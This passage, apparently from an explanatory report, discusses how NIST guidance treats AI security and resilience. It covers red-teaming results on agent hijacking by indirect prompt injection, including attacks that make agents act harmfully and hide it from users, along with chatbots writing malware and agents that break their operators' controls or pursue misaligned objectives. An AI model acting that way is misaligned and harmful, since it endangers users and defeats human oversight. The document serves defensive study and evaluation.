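The malware in this case could fall under section 3.3 either as "unauthorized use", if the chatbot's terms of service forbid it, or as misuse, which the section includes under resilience. By 2024, NIST had taken the second approach and regarded not helping an attacker as a form of resilience. In MS-2.7-007, red-teamers assess "resilience against" prompt injection, data poisoning and abuse "to facilitate attacks on other systems".

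This stretches the word's meaning considerably. A chatbot that writes malware on request has not gone through an adverse event, and it is already performing its normal function, which is writing code. A professional security tester could request the same code with the provider's permission, and that would not be misuse. The chatbot would still be just as capable of helping a criminal, and that capability is part of the risk NIST describes.

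"Safe" fits better because it covers danger to life, health and property, and an attack on a hospital threatens all three. NIST also links information security to "safe", and under MS-2.6-006 it wants organizations to verify that their systems properly handle requests that could facilitate cyberattacks. The mapping as a whole is therefore defensible, but an organization would do better to split the risk. It could assess attacks on its system under "secure and resilient", and attacks that others carry out with its system mainly under "safe".

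### The nine actions under Measure 2.7

NIST does not sort the actions under Measure 2.7 into prevention and recovery, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

| Action | What NIST suggests | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| MS-2.7-001 | Assess threats such as backdoors, data breaches and theft of model weights | prevention |
| MS-2.7-002 | Compare security and resilience "related to content provenance" with industry standards | provenance |
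| MS-2.7-003 | Survey users on their satisfaction with AI content and whether they think it authentic | provenance |
| MS-2.7-004 | Choose metrics for how well security measures work, such as the number of unauthorized access attempts | prevention |
| MS-2.7-005 | Measure the reliability of watermarks, digital signatures, access controls and similar methods | provenance, some prevention |
| MS-2.7-006 | Measure how often the organization carries out security recommendations, and how quickly the system improves after incidents | recovery, in part |
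| MS-2.7-007 | Red-team the system against abuse, prompt injection, data poisoning and other attacks | prevention |
| MS-2.7-008 | Verify that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) has not weakened safety and security controls | prevention |
| MS-2.7-009 | Regularly verify that security measures still work | prevention |

Five of the nine mainly concern prevention. Three are mostly about content provenance, meaning where a piece of content came from and who has changed it. A watermark may help a viewer recognize an AI-generated photograph, but it is little help in judging whether the system that made it could survive an attack. Provenance is prominent because it was one of the four topics that the public working group behind the profile concentrated on, along with governance, testing before deployment, and incident disclosure.

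Only MS-2.7-006 comes close to addressing recovery, but it covers improving after an incident rather than restoring service. In the Playbook, NIST suggested that red-teamers check whether the system can return to normal function, but it did not repeat this suggestion in MS-2.7-007.

Most of the advice on recovery is elsewhere in the profile. Under MS-2.6-005, a safety action, organizations verify that a system can "handle, recover from, and repair errors" when it detects a security threat. Govern 6.2, on failures of third-party systems, includes rehearsed response plans, redundancy for data and model weights, and tested fallbacks. NIST says the fallbacks may be manual, so the water plant's printed table would count. Manage 2.3 covers recovery plans for previously unknown risks, Manage 2.4 the criteria for deactivating a system, and Manage 4.3 reviews of whether recovery worked.

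The tags make this advice hard to find. NIST tags the action on redundancy only with harmful bias and homogenization, and the action on fallbacks only with information integrity. It links neither risk to "secure and resilient". An organization that collected only the actions tagged with the characteristic's four risks would miss both. It would also miss MS-2.7-003 and MS-2.7-005, even though they are under Measure 2.7. Reading all the actions under each subcategory is safer than relying on the tags.

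### The missing thresholds

None of these actions includes a number. NIST does not specify how many injection attacks a system should resist, or how soon it should be running again after a failure. One objection is that this lets an organization call almost anything secure and resilient.

The wording of Measure 2.7 strengthens the objection. Under Measure 2.6, an organization has to demonstrate that its system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, but under Measure 2.7 it only has to evaluate and document security and resilience. A company could therefore satisfy Measure 2.7 by recording that all ten of its test attacks succeeded and that the system took three days to recover.

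NIST replies that thresholds need human judgment in context. It argues in the framework that acceptable risk depends on the application and changes over time. An hour without recommendations is a nuisance for a film website, but the water plant's operators might manage for only half an hour. NIST also concedes that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure trustworthiness, and warns that people can oversimplify or game existing measures. Organizations should follow any rules their sector already has on acceptable risk. If there are none, NIST suggests in the Playbook that they base their plans on established practices such as enterprise risk management.

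A calculation supports NIST's caution. Suppose a standard required chatbots to block 95% of injection attempts. If each attempt is independent, the chance of blocking 20 in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. An attacker with 20 tries would get through at least once about 64% of the time, and one with 100 tries more than 99% of the time. The same 95% rate might be adequate for a system that locks out users after two failed attempts but useless for one that reads thousands of web pages a day.

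But this is only an argument against a universal threshold. Measure 2.7 could still require organizations to set and meet their own thresholds, as Measure 2.6 does by referring to their risk tolerance. Elsewhere, NIST expects organizations to determine and document their risk tolerances (Map 1.5) and to set minimum thresholds for approving a deployment (action GV-1.3-002 in the generative AI profile). NIST tagged GV-1.3-002 with weapons information, confabulation and dangerous content, but not with information security. Adding "and are within the organization's risk tolerance" to Measure 2.7 would answer most of the objection without NIST having to choose a single number.

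NIST's more recent work suggests that a single test before deployment is inadequate. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. Continuous monitoring would still require thresholds, because an organization has to decide which readings should set off an alarm.

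## NIST's security tests, controls and profiles since 2025

According to NIST's *AI Research*, a web page on security and resilience last updated in August 2026, existing frameworks and guidance cannot fully address evasion, model extraction, membership inference, attacks on availability and other attacks on machine learning. Evasion means getting a model to misjudge an input, as the stickers on the stop sign do. Model extraction means copying a model by using its answers, as the rival company did with its million questions. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker who learns that a woman's scan helped to train a cancer model, for example, also learns that she was probably a cancer patient.

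Since 2025 NIST has worked on this gap with a taxonomy of attacks, tests of AI agents, a set of security controls and two profiles. Most of this work concerns attackers, so it adds more to "secure" than to "resilient". Much of it is still in draft.

### A taxonomy of attacks

In March 2025 NIST (2025) published the final version of *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also has a glossary. Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) reports that NIST treats predictive and generative AI separately and warns that current defences are still developing.

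Three of the attacks from section 3.3 might be sorted like this:

| | Stickers on a stop sign | False "not spam" reports | Copying a model through its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | predictive | predictive | predictive or generative |
| Stage | after deployment | training | after deployment |
| Goal | a wrong output | a filter that lets advertisements through | a working copy |
| Capability | altering what the camera sees | adding training data | sending many queries |
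| Useful knowledge | how similar vision models fail | that the filter learns from users' reports | which questions reveal the most |

Sorting attacks this way helps an organization choose its defences. Checking the training data could stop the spammer but not the stickers, and limiting queries would slow down only the rival company. The taxonomy also avoids a problem in section 3.3, because an organization can describe all three attacks without deciding whether anyone's access was "unauthorized".

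The draft of 9 November 2026, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), has the same title but focuses on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. NIST has added a separate index of attacks on agents. An attacker can do more harm by misleading an agent than by misleading a chatbot, because the agent might transfer money rather than just give a bad answer.

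Both editions mainly address security. They also cover ways to manage the consequences of attacks, which is part of resilience, but as taxonomies of attacks they exclude other disruptions, such as a storm that destroys a sensor.

### Testing whether agents can be hijacked

In January 2025, NIST's AI Safety Institute tested one of these attacks, agent hijacking, which is indirect prompt injection aimed at an agent. The institute's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it has since changed its name again, replacing "AI" with "super intelligence".

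The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich, on agents running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task, such as summarizing the day's emails, and comes across text that directs it to do something harmful. The attack succeeds if the agent follows that direction.

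Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks fairly well; the strongest succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers from NIST and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on workspace tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about an agent's environment.

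The model was the same in both measurements. A company that tested it only with known attacks could have documented the 11% success rate under Measure 2.7 in good faith and badly underestimated its risk, because a low rate can result from weak testing as well as from a secure system.

The testers also looked at five harmful tasks separately. On average the attacks succeeded 57% of the time, but both the success rate and the damage varied widely between tasks. In the average, sending a harmless email to a stranger counts as much as running a malicious program that could open the user's computer to further attacks. An organization that sets a threshold for the average could therefore meet it with a system that fails on the most dangerous task.

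When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the chance of all 25 failing would have been less than one in a billion (0.43²⁵). The chances must therefore have varied widely, with some attacks working nearly every time and others hardly ever. An attack with a 2% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 25 independent attempts about 40% of the time, but a test that tries each attack once can easily miss it. The success rate over repeated attempts also can't be calculated reliably from the average for a single attempt.

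#### The 2026 competition

A larger study covers models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI worked with the security company Gray Swan, its British counterpart and several AI developers to analyse a public competition in which people tried to hijack 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 participants in 41 scenarios. Agents used tools such as shopping or banking services in 18 scenarios, worked on programming tasks in 15, and operated a computer by mouse and keyboard in eight.

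Participants had to get the agent to take the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, to hide it from the user in its final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack.

These lower rates are not comparable with the 81% from the earlier test, which is the success rate of the single best attack after the testers had refined it. The competition's rates include every attempt, and participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. The overall success rate is 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks submitted. The requirement to hide the attack also lowered the rates.

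The participants, however, had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in practice. Even so, 0.5% is one success in 200 attempts, and successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

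CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way around. A test made up of attacks that beat weak models would therefore overstate a strong model's security. The organizers have repeated the competition to keep up with new models and attacks, most recently in August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

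Both studies measure security, but they measure resilience only in the sense of withstanding an attack. The scenarios end once the agent has taken the harmful action or finished without taking it, so the results don't show how quickly anyone noticed, stopped the agent or repaired the damage. The rule about hiding the attack still matters for recovery, because a user who gets a normal-looking summary of the day's emails has no reason to start recovering.

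### Control overlays

When a test reveals a weakness, an organization needs to know what to do about it. NIST already publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for all kinds of information systems. A control is a single safeguard, such as giving each user only the access they need. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes overlays as fully specified sets of controls and guidance that NIST adapts from its standard sets for a particular purpose.

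NIST proposed overlays for AI in August 2025 under the name COSAiS, and renamed the project COSIS in October 2026 to fit the new official term. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five use cases:

- adapting and using generative AI, such as a chatbot assistant
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several AI agents together
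- security controls for AI developers

The project is late. NIST first aimed to release a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it had only an annotated outline for predictive AI. It postponed the first full drafts to between April and June and planned, if resources allowed, to finish the series in 2027. It had announced no full drafts by early December.

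The outline by NIST (2026) describes how NIST matches the attacks in its 2025 taxonomy with controls from the catalogue and then adapts those controls to AI. NIST assumes that the organization already has the standard controls for a "moderate" impact system. The two examples are a system that reads sensor data, predicts which machines will fail and orders the maintenance, and a system that screens job applicants.

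The overlays are meant to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they follow the definition of "secure" in section 3.3. Although their method starts from attacks, the outline's list of possible controls includes fail-safe procedures, automatic voltage controls and alarms for environmental conditions, which would also help a system withstand a storm or a power fault.

The outline has a larger gap in recovery. It proposes no controls from the SP 800-53 families for contingency planning, which includes backups and restoring systems, or incident response. NIST assumes the organization already has these controls, which may be why it left them out. But it makes the same assumption about least privilege, which means giving users only the access they need, and still includes that control with new guidance for AI.

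AI systems also need new guidance on recovery. If an attacker slowly poisons the maintenance system's data and the organization discovers it after six months, restoring last week's backup would restore a poisoned model. The organization would have to find out when the poisoning began and retrain the model on data it still trusts, which ordinary advice on backups may not cover. NIST describes its list as incomplete and has invited suggestions, so the drafts could still add this guidance.

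### The Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) gives recovery a clearer place, because NIST organizes the profile by its Cybersecurity Framework, the general guide that section 3.3 also refers readers to. "Recover" is one of the framework's six functions, alongside Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect and Respond. The profile has a table for each function, although the one for Recover takes up only six of the 72 pages of tables.

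They divide the subject into three focus areas. "Secure" means protecting an organization's AI systems, including their data and suppliers. "Defend" means using AI for cybersecurity, for example to pick out the real threats from thousands of alerts. "Thwart" means withstanding attackers who use AI themselves. At the water plant, "Secure" would cover the chlorine system, "Defend" would cover an AI tool that monitors the plant's network, and "Thwart" would cover the risk that an employee falls for a phishing email a criminal wrote with a chatbot.

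Megas and colleagues associate resilience mainly with Thwart, which they describe as "building resilience to protect against new AI-enabled threat vectors". Here, the organization under attack has to be resilient. A plant with no AI could be a target of AI-written phishing and would need this resilience as much as any other plant. The profile is also meant for organizations that want to defend themselves against such attacks, whether or not they use AI.

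In the AI RMF, by contrast, resilience is a property of the AI system and the ecosystem around it. A plant can withstand an attack that its AI system does not, and vice versa. When junk requests shut down the chlorine system, the plant withstood the attack because the operators had a printed table. A phishing email could equally shut down the plant's offices while the chlorine system kept working.

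Thwart's use of "resilience" also differs from that of the generative AI profile, in which a chatbot shows resilience by not helping criminals attack other systems. Under Thwart, the same attack tests the victim's resilience. When an organization reports good resilience, it could now mean that its AI system recovers from failures, that its chatbot refuses to write malware, or that its staff can cope with malware from someone else's chatbot. The draft does not settle which meaning applies because its glossary is still to come.

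The profile is also narrower in scope than section 3.3. It covers only cybersecurity, so an organization can't rely on it for accidents such as a change in customers' habits that makes a model's predictions useless. Megas and colleagues took comments until 30 January 2026 and intended to use them for an initial public draft. No later version seems to have appeared.

### Critical infrastructure

NIST's planned critical infrastructure profile is closer to the 2023 meaning of resilience. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) is a concept note of about two pages, published in April 2026, for a profile that will use the AI RMF's characteristics. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as water and power services, have to worry about worn-out equipment and storms as well as hackers.

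Sheh and Stanley list graceful degradation and fail-safe operation among the sector's "stringent requirements." They are right to list both, because a system can have one without the other. The water plant needs a system that gives partial advice while the readings support it and then stops. The new profile could fill a gap, because the Core's testing tasks leave out graceful degradation.

One of the examples in the note is a system that degrades "gracefully and transparently" and alerts human supervisors so that they can take further measures. The wording in Section 3.3 is "safely and gracefully". Transparency is a useful addition because the printed table helps only if the operators realize they need it. Another example is a monitoring system that resists hostile inputs and also watches for conditions outside the range in which engineers have verified it. Such a system would be prepared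 for both an attack and a bloom of an unfamiliar kind of algae.

The note calls for "adversarial robustness", although the AI RMF puts resistance to attacks under "secure and resilient" and robustness under "valid and reliable". Sheh and Stanley do intend to harmonize definitions across AI, infrastructure and related fields, and they ask readers to report sources of confusion, contradiction and ambiguity.

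These are still plans. NIST's *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* invites operators and suppliers to join a group that will advise on the work. In August NIST said the profile was still in development, and no draft seems to have followed. For now, a water company will have to decide for itself how far a system may degrade before it must stop.

### Incidents with and without an attacker

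NIST's most recent work on incidents covers the widest range of causes. On 14 May 2026, more than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, and in November NIST published the findings as Internal Report 8621. According to NIST's bulletin on the report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), AI incident management covers cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

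All four have happened at the water plant: the altered readings, the manager's false entries, the dead sensor and the very large dose at dinner time. These cases fall under different characteristics in the 2023 definitions. A single response plan still makes sense for the first hour, while the operator can't yet tell them apart, even if the repairs will differ.

The newest part of NIST's security work addresses unintended actions by AI agents. In January 2026, NIST requested information on the security of AI agents in a notice that mentions both hijacking and agents that pursue misaligned objectives (Federal Register, 2026). In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's controls without direction from the operator or an attacker.

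These incidents, like the case of a chlorine system that finds a password to the pumps, fit the definition of "secure" awkwardly. They fit "resilient" better, at least if an agent that breaks its limits counts as an "unexpected adverse event". They also fit "safe" better if the agent endangers people or property.

The follow-up work that NIST lists in November's bulletin is mostly about response and recovery. It includes an update of its general guidelines on incident response, resources for companies that develop models, and better ways to collect evidence and share information. NIST also wants to clarify who is responsible for what. If the water plant bought its system from a supplier who built it on another company's model, the plant would have the sensor logs, the supplier the software and the developer the model, so none of them alone could be sure of finding the cause of a bad dose.
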